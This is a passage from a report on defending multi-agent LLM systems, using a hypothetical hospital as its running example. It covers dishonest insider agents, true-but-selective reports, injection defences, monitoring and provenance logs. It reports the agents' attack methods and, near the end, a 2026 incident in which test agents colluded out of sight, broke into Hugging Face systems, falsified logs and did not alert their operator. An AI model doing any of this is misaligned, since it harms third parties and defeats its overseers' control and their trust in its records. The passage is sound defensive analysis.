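If every adviser weighs all four opinions equally, its own included, w is 0.25. With g = 0.2, the honest advisers move from 0 to 0.20 in the first round, then to 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44. The steps shrink because their starting opinion pulls harder the further they drift from it. They stop where x(t+1) equals x(t), which is at

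x = (1 − g)w / (1 − (1 − g)(1 − w)).

| Stubbornness g | Weight on the insider w | Opinion where honest advisers settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | about 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The most worrying result is in the first two rows, where the honest advisers have no lasting attachment to their starting opinions. The insider eventually wins them over completely, however little weight they give it. Lower weight and inertia only delay this. The insider doesn't need expertise or a good reputation, as long as it keeps its own position fixed. A little stubbornness in the honest advisers changes the outcome, because it pulls them back toward their starting opinions in every round.

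The insider's position also matters. Compared with an open debate, which settles at 0.5 in the example, a central coordinator protects the group from a dishonest adviser but leaves it badly exposed to a dishonest coordinator. In the hospital's normal arrangement, the advisers talk only to the coordinator. If the coordinator is the insider, every adviser settles at 1 − g, or 0.8, whatever weights the coordinator would have received in an open debate. If the heart adviser is the insider and an honest coordinator gives each of the four advisers equal weight, the coordinator settles at about 0.38 and the other three advisers at about 0.31.

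### How well the model fits language-model agents

Language-model agents argue in sentences instead of calculating weighted averages, so the equation could easily have failed to describe them. Abedini and colleagues tested the equation with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a request. One agent in each group received a randomly chosen wrong answer and instructions to defend it as its own view. Every agent stated a probability for each option before the discussion and after each of ten rounds.

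When the researchers fitted the equation to complete discussions, it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the stated probabilities, depending on the model and the type of question. In a harder test, they fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, where it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation. The fit was worst for the smallest model, whose stated probabilities fluctuated more.

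The results also matched the predicted order of positions. Abedini and colleagues used questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, and measured how often an attacker turned an initially right answer into a wrong one. In groups of six, the rate was 65% with the attacker at the centre, 33% when all the agents communicated with each other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge.

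Agents could answer these questions from general knowledge, and the attacker argued for a random wrong option. An insider that chooses a plausible falsehood about a rare drug interaction might be more persuasive. But real systems rarely debate for ten rounds, so a persistent agent has less time to persuade the others.

### Three remedies and what they cost

The equation suggests that adding honest agents, making them more stubborn, or giving the insider less weight would reduce the insider's influence. Doubling the group from four equally weighted advisers to eight halves the insider's weight w, and with stubbornness g = 0.2 the honest advisers settle at 0.33 instead of 0.5. In the experiments, growing the group from four to eight agents also generally reduced the attacker's success, but it could not make up for an attacker at the centre. The hospital would pay for each extra agent's reading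 and writing in every round.

The hospital could make its advisers more stubborn without extra computing by instructing them to hold to their initial assessment or to ground every answer in a verified database. Such instructions mostly lowered the attacker's success, and making the honest agents more persuasive produced the most consistent gains. The smallest model remained vulnerable under all the instructions, apparently because it could not stay in its assigned character.

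The drawback is that agents that resist persuasion by a liar may also resist correction by an agent that is right. A kidney adviser that has confused milligrams with micrograms would then stick to its error and pull the group towards it, as an insider would.

Giving the insider less weight avoids both drawbacks, but requires knowing which agent to distrust. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner ask ten questions with known answers, weight each agent by its accuracy, and tell the others to follow the highly weighted ones. With the model Qwen3-235B, this cut the attacker's success rate from 22% to 3%. But an attacker that answered the ten questions correctly and then began to lie succeeded 61% of the time, far more than with no defence, because its high score led the other agents to follow it. When the owner also rescored the agents on a random fifth of the later questions, the success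 rate fell to 8%.

The attacker in that test knew exactly when the ten questions would come, which a real insider might not. But the remedy also assumes that the owner has a steady supply of questions with known answers that resemble the agents' usual questions. The hospital has these for textbook cases, where its agents need the least help. An insider that lies only about its owner's drug would answer nearly all of them correctly.

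### Preventing agreement

An insider may only want to stop the group from reaching a conclusion. If the four advisers cannot agree, the doctor gets no recommendation, or gets it too late. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, using groups of four GPT-4o agents. Each agent started at a random whole number between 0 and 20, and the honest agents had ten rounds of short messages and moves to reach the same number.

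The researchers told each of three honest agents to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and ran each of the ten possible combinations 50 times. The fourth agent was an attacker or, in the comparison runs, a neutral agent. The agents reached agreement in 95% of the comparison runs, 86% of the runs in which a hidden instruction told the fourth agent to prevent agreement, and 83% of the runs with a trained attacker.

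The fall from 95% is too large to be due to chance, since each figure comes from 500 runs. The gap between the two attackers is about three points, with a margin of error of more than four, so the study does not establish that training made the attacker more effective.

The effect of an attacker also varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Three suggestible agents agreed in 96% of runs without an attacker and in 72% with the prompted one, while three stubborn agents went only from 90% to 88%. Both the smaller drop and the lower starting rate match what the equation predicts about stubbornness. However, two stubborn agents and a neutral one agreed more often under attack, in 92% and 96% of runs compared with 82%. Some of this must be noise, since each figure comes from 50 runs. The comparison may also have been uneven, because Sun and colleagues require all honest agents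 to agree, which means four agents in the runs without an attacker but only three in the attacked runs.

No number from 0 to 20 was more correct than another, so the honest agents had only their own positions to defend. Real advisers would have evidence to cite, though an insider could dispute that too.

### A lie that outlasts the liar

In the groups discussed so far, agents exchanged opinions, and each could have answered alone. But agents often depend on one another for facts. For example, only the interactions adviser may have looked at the patient's current medicines. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) built 120 small puzzles of this sort in *When Truth Is Distributed*. An object moves between several places, and each of five agents sees only some of the moves. Together, the agents have enough information to work out where the object ended up. In the deceptive version, one of the two agents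 that saw the last move lies about it.

Yan and colleagues ran every puzzle with groups of five agents built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. At least three of four honest agents settled on the truth in 72.5% of runs when the fifth agent was also honest, but in only 14.2% when it lied. In about half of the failures with a liar, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest no location won a majority. Grok-4.5 did best when all the agents were honest and worst when one lied, so being good at combining reports did not protect a group against a false one.

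The other witness to the last move kept telling the truth, and the remaining three agents mentioned the two accounts about equally often. By the final round, however, 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's version and only 25.4% the honest witness's. The lies had an advantage because each presented an older location as the latest news. An agent could accept that the honest witness had seen the object in the pantry and still believe that someone had moved it afterwards. If nobody else was in the room at that later time, the honest reports may not contradict the lie, and the most careful answer would be "unknown". Some of the loss is therefore probably unavoidable when a group has only testimony. The models also used little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more might have helped.

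About 85% of the final gap between honest and deceived groups had appeared as soon as the agents read one another's reports, before they discussed anything. Yan and colleagues then tested GPT-5.5 groups in which the liar gave its report and left. When the departing agent contributed nothing instead, the other four found the truth in 93 of 120 runs, which shows that they did not need its evidence. When it left a false report behind, they found the truth in only 37 and kept citing the lie to one another after the liar had gone.

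The Friedkin–Johnsen equation would not predict this for agents with some stubbornness, because their starting opinions would draw them back once the unmoving agent left, and its influence would fade. Here most agents began with no view about where the object was, so they had nothing to return to. They also passed the lie on as a fact someone had observed, and the claim did not weaken as they repeated it. If a dishonest adviser were removed from the hospital's system, its past reports would therefore still influence the other agents, much as copies of a poisoned document remain in memory after the document is deleted.

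Adding three observers who had seen none of the moves to the discussion made the groups more cautious. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true location also fell. This caution could be useful in a hospital, where "we don't know" is often much better than a confident wrong dose, although it does not recover the right dose.

### How many dishonest members a group can survive

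Computer scientists have long studied how a group of machines can reach a common decision when some of them send false messages. They call such machines Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. The central result is that a group of n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1,

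so fewer than a third may be faulty. Four agents can tolerate one, and seven can tolerate two.

In a group of three, one liar can keep the honest members from agreeing. Suppose a coordinator must tell two advisers, A and B, whether to approve a drug. It tells A "yes" and B "no". When the advisers compare notes, B reports hearing "no". A would get the same report if the coordinator had told both advisers "yes" and B were lying, so A cannot tell which of the two to believe. With a fourth member and still only one liar, the honest members can compare enough reports to reach the same decision. Unforgeable signatures also defeat this particular trick, because B can show A the coordinator's signed "no".

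The bound guarantees only that the honest members can reach a common decision, which may be false. It also applies only to groups that follow a suitable fixed procedure for exchanging and counting messages, whereas the agents in these experiments tried to persuade one another. One liar among five is within the bound, but was enough to ruin most of the groups in the puzzles about moving objects.

A one-third limit on dishonest members also requires a fixed number of members. *SoK*, a review by Yang, Xu and colleagues, points out that the dishonest share can change during a run if agents may join freely or create new agents. If a supplier can register ten advisers as easily as one, it can exceed any such limit unless the hospital controls who counts as a member.

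### When agreement is not independent

A more basic difficulty is that the bound counts faulty members without asking whether they fail together. People trust a vote because they expect different voters to make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94.

With seven such advisers the figure rises to nearly 99%.

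Now suppose all the advisers read the same guideline library, and in 10% of cases the library is wrong and they all repeat its error. In the other 90% of cases each adviser is right with probability 0.944, so its overall accuracy is still 85%. The majority of three is now right only about 89% of the time, and adding more advisers cannot raise that above 90%. Checking each adviser's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference, because each adviser is as accurate as before.

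A shared model has a similar effect. If the hospital's four advisers run on one company's model, a single flaw or malicious update could make all four faulty, even though they appear to be separate. The system would then be far beyond the bound. *SoK* lists shared prompts, models and sources as reasons why agreement can overstate the evidence behind it.

An insider that serves as the retriever can exploit shared sources because it selects pages for every agent. Using advisers from different companies, with different sources, would restore some independence, but it would also bring in more outside suppliers, any of which might plant an insider.

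### Misleading a group with true reports

A dishonest adviser need not say anything false. Recall the heart adviser that cites the one trial in which a competing drug disturbed the heart rhythm and leaves out the five that found no problem. Invented numbers show how much this can achieve. Suppose a trial finds a disturbance with probability 0.8 if the drug is harmful and 0.1 if it is not, and the coordinator starts out undecided. The single trial multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which raises the probability of harm from 50% to 89%. All six trials together multiply the odds by

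8 × (0.2/0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.004,

which leaves a probability of less than half a percent.

The coordinator's arithmetic is right in both cases, and every sentence in the adviser's report is true, but the coordinator wrongly treats the trial as though the adviser had picked it at random. If the coordinator knew that the adviser would cite a positive trial whenever at least one of the six was positive, the report would show only that at least one was. The probability of harm would then be about 68%, well below 89% but still far from the truth. To get close to the truth, the coordinator has to see the five trials that the adviser left out.

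Several insiders can divide such a selection among themselves, so that no single report looks one-sided. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lying with Truths*, using posts about six real news events that had led to rumours. They define the attack as one in which every item is true on its own, but the whole set makes a false explanation seem more likely than the correct one. A team of attacking agents selected true posts, arranged them to suggest a causal link that did not exist, and published them through separate accounts. Other agents, acting as neutral analysts, then read these posts mixed with ordinary ones and drew their own conclusions.

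Across 14 models, the analysts adopted the false explanation in an average of 74.4% of cases with commercial models and 70.6% with openly available ones. Selecting the posts seems to have mattered more than ordering them. For one event, removing the agent that ordered the posts lowered the success rate only from 77.0% to 69.7%.

Hu and colleagues argue that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible because they do more to connect the pieces. Their evidence is mixed. Small models trained for reasoning accepted the false explanation more often than comparable ordinary models, and asking two models to think step by step raised the rate by three to five points. But among the commercial models, the larger versions of GPT-4.1 were less susceptible than the smaller ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the newest models in the test, had the lowest rate of all, at 42.4%. Most of the models date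 from 2024 and 2025, so today's rates may well be lower.

In the next stage of the experiment, Hu and colleagues passed the conclusions of several analysts to a majority vote, or to an AI judge that could also read the original posts. Both accepted the false explanation more than half the time, and the judge did only slightly better than the vote. The analysts had worked separately and honestly, but they had all read the same curated posts, so their agreement added almost no evidence beyond a single analyst's conclusion. The judge gained little from reading the original posts because they were true. In the experiment with forged records described earlier, by contrast, giving the final agent the source removed its errors. Checking a report against its sources can reveal misstatements, but detecting a misleading selection also requires looking for what is missing.

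## What preventive controls leave uncovered, and the case for and against monitoring

The hospital would sensibly try to keep false content out before paying for a monitor. Preventive controls, usually authentication, permissions, filters and votes, block a message or an action according to rules the operator sets in advance. All four are worth having, but a dishonest heart adviser or a well-made forged guideline can get past all of them.

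### Authentication and permissions

A signature shows that the heart adviser sent a message, not that the message is true. A trusted identity can make a lie harder to find. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber-security agencies from five countries, describes a purchasing agent that other agents trust. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Every action carries the agent's own identity, so the logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Signatures still help an investigator afterwards if the hospital has recorded who claimed what.

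Permissions limit what an agent can read and do. If only the ordering agent can contact the pharmacy, the heart adviser cannot place an order even when an attacker controls it. But the adviser is authorised to give opinions, and a false opinion is all its supplier needs. The same guidance describes a human insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

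Some newer designs track data through a whole task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers, describes one called CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. This prevents text from a web page from hijacking a command unnoticed.

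Preventive designs can be very effective against hijacking. The defence in *SPILLWAY* (2026) let no attack succeed in any of the 12 settings of its main tests. In a further banking test, with attack texts tuned to beat a different defence, it let through one of 144 attacks. But strict rules can also stop agents from doing their work. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports an experiment with the small model GPT-4o mini in which, without an added defence, 45% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 70% of its users' tasks. CaMeL cut successful attacks to 5% but completed tasks to 32.5%. With a filter called PromptArmor, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75% of the tasks.

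Even a hospital that accepted CaMeL's drawbacks would not get a check on whether claims are true. The hospital wants guidelines to influence doses, so it cannot block that influence with the kind of data rule that stops a web page from determining who receives an email.

### Filters and votes

Filters come closer to judging content because they inspect it, but many look for instructions, which a false claim need not contain. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that plant false data instead of commands. The attacker fills in a field that outsiders can edit, formatting the text so that the agent mistakes part of it for a trusted field. The filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of 935 ordinary instruction attacks (35%) and none of the 108 false-data attacks. Another safeguard, AlignmentCheck, allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other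 14 to a human.

A more thorough filter could compare each statement with the medical literature. It would still let through statements that mislead only in combination, like the true posts from which the analysts in Hu and colleagues' study drew false conclusions.

A vote can overrule a false claim without anyone having to identify it, but only if most voters are honest and form their opinions independently. Suppose four advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. At least three of them are right in 89% of cases. If one adviser instead always gives the wrong answer, a majority for the right answer needs all three honest advisers to be right, which happens in only

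0.85³ ≈ 61%

of cases. The vote ties in another 33% and goes the wrong way in 6%. The ties at least tell the doctor that something is in dispute. If all four advisers have read the same doctored guideline, however, the vote may be unanimous and wrong.

### A test of four defences together

Controls that are weak alone might still work well together. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, published in September 2026, tested this on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns the work, four specialists retrieve documents, run code, analyse results and check compliance, and the sixth agent writes the output. The attacker controls some of the content the agents read, but none of the agents. The researchers wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes into the system and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. They tested three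 models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate among them.

At first the agents had only written instructions to refuse unauthorised requests, and 31.2% of attacks succeeded. The researchers then added four defences:

- signatures on every message between agents, with a record of its provenance;
- filters on everything that enters or leaves an agent;
- limits on which tools each agent can use;
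- an anomaly detector, which compares the traffic with a map of which agents should be writing to which.

The paper reports a success rate of 4.2% with all four in place. The table shows the success rate for each type of route, and its last column gives the average weighted by the number of routes of each type.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool outputs (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Manipulating the orchestrator (3) | All 14 routes |
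|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Signatures and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Limits on tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26% |
| Anomaly detector | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 22% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The average for all four defences comes to 3.2%, not 4.2%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but either figure is far below the average for any single defence, which was never less than 18%. The defences work well together because each covers routes that the others leave open.

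The anomaly detector is itself a monitor, a separate agent that can read every message but change none. It flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and steps out of order. It did more than any preventive control against manipulation of the orchestrator but little against poisoned tool outputs, perhaps because an agent that has read one can keep sending messages to the usual recipients. The drop from 31.2% to 4.2% is therefore a result for prevention and monitoring combined. The paper gives no figure for the three preventive controls without the detector, so it is unclear how much the detector added.

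The signatures probably look more effective in this test than they would be in the hospital. According to the paper, they work because injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature, which explains why they stop a message that an outsider slips into the channel. But an honest agent that relies on a poisoned web page still signs its report with a valid key, and so does a planted insider. The provenance record might help with the honest agent, if the receiver checks it.

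One financial system running on 2024 models is also a narrow basis for predictions. Newer models resist overt instructions better, which would lower the starting figure. But real attackers would adapt to the defences, whereas the test used a fixed set of texts. The paper cites a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

The test's definition of a successful attack matters most for the hospital, because a kidney adviser that reports a false dose is acting within its permitted scope, and the test would count this as a failed attack. The results are good evidence for combining defences against hijacked agents, but they provide almost no evidence about false claims.

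### The argument for monitoring

The case for monitoring rests on five premises:

1. The claims in the system come from parties under different control.
2. The operator cannot presume that all of these parties are honest and uncompromised.
3. Preventive controls do not judge whether a claim is true.
4. False content that gets in can spread to other agents and persist.
5. A monitor can catch enough of this content, early enough, at a bearable cost.

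If all five hold, the operator should monitor.

Whether control is divided depends on the system. It is plainly divided in the hospital, but the argument here largely does not apply to a system that one team builds, runs and supplies with its own documents, at least until an attacker gets in.

The presumption of honesty fails even if deception is rare, because one compromised party is enough. Researchers have shown many times that outsiders can mislead agents, but evidence of attacks outside the laboratory is more uneven. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces a list of the main security risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit group known for such lists. It calls the risks lived experience and names an attack on Gemini as a case of memory poisoning, but it names no incident for forged messages between agents or for false signals that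 cascade through a system. Nobody knows how often suppliers plant dishonest agents.

The third premise is true of authentication and permissions by design. It is less clearly true of filters, since a filter could compare claims with evidence. But such a filter would function as a monitor, so the exception hardly weakens the argument.

The experiments on memory and on group discussion also show that false content can spread and persist, though the extent depends heavily on the design.

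Experiments are needed to show whether a monitor can catch enough deceptive content with acceptable drawbacks, and the answer will differ between systems. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) offers encouraging evidence from medical multi-agent systems. In its defence, a model judges whether the observations about the patient support a piece of text. The researchers wrote attacks to get around this check, for example by presenting a recommendation as a clinical finding or claiming it had already been verified. These attacks steered the system to the attacker's choice in 19–52% of cases without the defence and in 3–14% with it.

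The most useful finding is that a model that had followed an injected text usually rejected the same text when asked to check it against the patient's observations. A monitor may therefore not need to be more capable than the agents it watches, as long as its task is to check the text rather than follow it. However, this check works only when the observations bear on the claim. A forged guideline about a rare drug interaction might contradict nothing in the patient's record.

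The burden of monitoring depends largely on how many honest claims the monitor flags, and these false alarms matter more the rarer deception is. People also have to read the alarms, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can work faster than humans can monitor them and that their logs are long, repetitive and hard to extract useful information from.

### Objections to monitoring

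The hospital might do better to simplify its system than to monitor it. It could merge the four advisers into one agent and replace the open library and shared memory with a store that specialists review and agents can only read. Fewer parties would then supply claims, and agents could not spread a false entry through shared memory. For a small hospital, this is probably the right first step and perhaps the only one it needs.

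A reviewed, read-only library still leaves some gaps. Reviewers may approve a skilful forgery, and their approval then makes it more convincing. The library also doesn't stop an adviser from misquoting a guideline or citing only one trial out of six. Agents would also lose what they could have learned from earlier cases. The Frontier Model Forum similarly acknowledges that the restrictions it recommends on what agents can do may make them less useful. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) suggests a compromise that keeps the memory but treats every store as a trust boundary, with access controls and checks on whatever agents retrieve. If those checks examine what a passage claims, they are also a form of monitoring.

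A monitor is also a new target for attackers. If it is a language model, it reads the same hostile text as the agents, and an attacker can write that text to influence the monitor. The risk is greater if agents revise their work in response to its comments. Wibowo and Polyzos describe how a malicious critique, such as a complaint that a plan is too safe, can lead an agent to drop its safety constraints. A model used as a monitor might also misreport even without an attacker's influence, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it mislabelled other models' refusals.

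The best way to limit the harm from a captured monitor is to give it very little power. An attacker who captured the read-only detector in the six-agent test could silence its alarms or raise false ones, but could not rewrite a message. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends using several independent monitoring systems and denying agents write access to the logs. These measures don't remove the danger that staff will relax because no alarm has sounded.

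The objection about honest dissent is harder to answer. In the puzzles about moving objects, a monitor that flagged whoever disagreed with the group would often have singled out the honest witness instead of the liar. The joint guidance recommends lowering an agent's trust score when it behaves anomalously. That is reasonable if the agent suddenly requests passwords, but risky if it holds an unusual opinion.

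An alarm about an opinion should therefore prompt someone to check the evidence, and the adviser should keep its influence until they have. Even then, suppliers may learn that disagreement brings scrutiny. If they lose contracts because of alarms, they will have a reason to tune their advisers to agree with the others, and the hospital will lose the independent opinions it paid for.

Monitoring also requires collecting sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to watch prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and actions. In the hospital, these contain patients' diagnoses and perhaps suppliers' trade secrets, so the monitor's archive would be worth stealing. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an unsolved problem. The hospital can reduce the risk by collecting only the data each check needs. A monitor needs only the medical literature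 to check whether an adviser left out five trials, but it needs part of a patient's record to check whether the adviser really looked at that patient's current medicines.

### What official bodies ask of operators

The joint guidance of May 2026 goes furthest. It warns that one compromised agent can spread incorrect information and exploit a group's trust and consensus mechanisms. It advises operators to monitor agents' internal processes, flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does, compare agents' reports with system logs, and confirm the critical parts of an output against several sources. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for monitoring and alerts, along with a means of halting agents.

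The joint guidance proposes approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a human as well when the stakes are high. But agents that share a model or a library may all approve the same mistake. The human check can fail too. OWASP's list includes polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions.

The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A hospital that followed this advice would not let an agent send prescriptions, even with a monitor, and probably would not install the advisers either.

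The US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cyber security (CISA) have concentrated on agents that misbehave without an attacker. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity and validating and securing the monitors themselves. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines an incident as an action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, and it counts the effects of prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models as instructed. The definition therefore excludes much of what the hospital has to fear from outsiders and planted insiders.

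NIST is preparing more detailed American guidance. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt a standard catalogue of security controls to AI, which an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to call "super intelligence". NIST plans a set of controls for multi-agent systems, but by October it had released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and the measures against them, with comments open until 18 December.

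Operators who accept the case for monitoring still have little official help with it. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops in which practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods.

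## Recording who said what and on what evidence

A pharmacist who doubts a dose wants to know which document the dose came from and which agents handled it. A monitor needs the same information, whether it compares the agents' opinions or checks their claims against the evidence. The hospital usually cannot reconstruct this information afterwards, so it has to decide what to record before it chooses a detection method.

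### What a monitor must be able to see

Every entry in the record needs a verified identity for the agent that made it. The hospital should give each agent its own login and record which version was running, because a supplier may replace the model behind a name like "kidney adviser". For a supplier's product, the hospital may have to rely on the supplier for the version number.

Each claim also needs an exact source. "Hospital guideline" could mean any of several editions, so the record should name the document and page and include a fingerprint (cryptographic hash) of the text. This is a short code computed from the text, and changing even one character changes the code.

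The record should then show every change an agent makes when it summarises the claim or passes it on. The review *SoK* warns that a summary or handoff can lose the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision depends on.

Writes to the shared memory need more detail, because other agents may read them months later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, recommends storing each memory item with its source, the time of writing, its later changes and uses, and any conflict with newer evidence. The source matters because a dose that a doctor typed in should be treated differently from one that an agent inferred.

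Finally, a monitor must be able to see who authorized an agent to act. When the ordering agent sends a prescription, the record should show which doctor approved it, for which patient, and whether the approval covered one order or several.

### One claim from guideline to order

Suppose the drug maker's employee has slipped the doctored guideline into the library, and a doctor asks about a patient with kidney disease. A provenance record for the false dose might look like this, with the times and fingerprints left out.

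| Entry | Event | The claim at this point | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The library admits document 318 from a drug maker's account, without review | "500 mg twice a day is suitable in kidney disease (unpublished company data)" | – |
| 2 | The retriever sends page 12 to the kidney adviser | Unchanged | 1 |
| 3 | The kidney adviser, version 4.2, reports to the coordinator | "500 mg twice a day is suitable" | 2 |
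| 4 | The coordinator combines four opinions | "Guidelines support 500 mg twice a day" | 3 and three other reports |
| 5 | The coordinator saves the case to shared memory | "Recommended 500 mg twice a day for a kidney patient" | 4 |
| 6 | The doctor accepts and authorises one order for this patient | 500 mg twice a day | 4 |
| 7 | The ordering agent sends the order to the pharmacy | 500 mg twice a day | 6 |

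The pharmacist can use the last column to trace the order back to an unreviewed document from a company that sells the drug. The record also shows where the wording changed. The adviser left out the remark about unpublished data, and the coordinator described one page as "guidelines".

Suppose the adviser's report reaches the coordinator as plain text, without its source. The trail stops at entry 3. The pharmacist can't tell whether the adviser invented the dose, misread a sound guideline or repeated a forged one, and so can't distinguish a compromise by an insider from one by an outsider. If the other three advisers also relied on document 318, their agreement looks like independent support. Once the hospital withdraws the document, it will struggle to find copies of the dose, such as entry 5.

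Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much a claim changes as it passes from agent to agent. They passed claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted through five agents in a row. Each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next, although none received any new evidence. When the agents ran on five different small models and passed on only text, 31% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end, and 21% of the final versions contradicted the original. When each claim came with a record of its support status, source, evidence and history, 96% kept their meaning. When all five agents ran on the same model, 63% of the claims kept their meaning without the record and 97% with it.

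The experiment doesn't show which part of the record helped. An agent that receives the claim in a separate field may copy it, whereas an agent that receives loose text has to rewrite it. The hospital could use either effect by sending the original wording with every summary.

The agents preserved the provenance record less reliably than the meaning of the claims. At the fourth stage of the mixed chain, an agent running on Mistral 7B kept the meaning of 96% of the claims but returned complete provenance in only 65% of its outputs. Larger models would probably copy the fields more faithfully, but the hospital does not need to rely on this, because the software that carries messages between the agents can attach the record.

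### Who writes the record

Wang and colleagues distinguish entries by their origin. The software that runs the agents can log an event as it happens, such as the retriever sending page 12 to the kidney adviser. A person or model can infer a connection later, for example by judging that page 12 supports the dose. An agent can also declare a connection, as when the adviser cites page 12. Wang and colleagues consider the agent's declaration the weakest evidence, since an agent may cite a page that it did not use or that does not support the claim.

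Even a perfect log of events would show only that the adviser received page 12, not whether the page changed its advice. To find out, the hospital would have to run the adviser again without the page, and repeat this for each suspected influence. Researchers rarely record such dependencies either. *SoK* found that only one of 20 security evaluations that captured full runs of a multi-agent system reported an explicit dependency graph.

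An agent that can write its own records may also be able to falsify them. This was a hypothetical concern for most operators until the summer of 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, so some of them appear to have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages.

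METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents broke into parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

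OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to the pursuit of their test tasks, and many joined after reading messages from other agents. No outsider had compromised them, so a defence that looked only for outside attackers would have missed the cause. OpenAI also could not rely on the agents to report one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* notes that only a handful considered alerting the company, and none did.

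The investigators' records were extensive but incomplete. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it could see a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. Some communication took place elsewhere. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed the order of events and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

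METR found clear evidence of falsified activity records in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, and suspects the true share is somewhat higher. All the cases it found were small in scale, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the two accounts refer to different copies of the logs. Neither METR nor OpenAI explains the discrepancy.

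Some agents could also edit or delete logs stored in their own working environment. This did limited damage because those logs were not the authoritative copy. The hospital therefore needs a component that the agents cannot alter to write the records and store them outside the agents' reach. This component should also observe each event directly, because even a protected log can contain a false report of what an agent did.

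In the hospital, the message router could record what each adviser receives and sends, and the pharmacy's system could record each order on arrival. The hospital can't place a recorder inside a supplier's servers, so it has to rely on what the supplier reports about activity there. It can still compare its own log with the pharmacy's records. An order at the pharmacy with no matching approval in the hospital's log would show that something had gone wrong, even if the ordering agent's own account looked complete.

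Individual logins also matter. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test agents shared a login for the package service, so the login alone could not identify who had acted. Someone also has to read the records, and METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case in which the model lied about the records, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

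### Making the records hard to change

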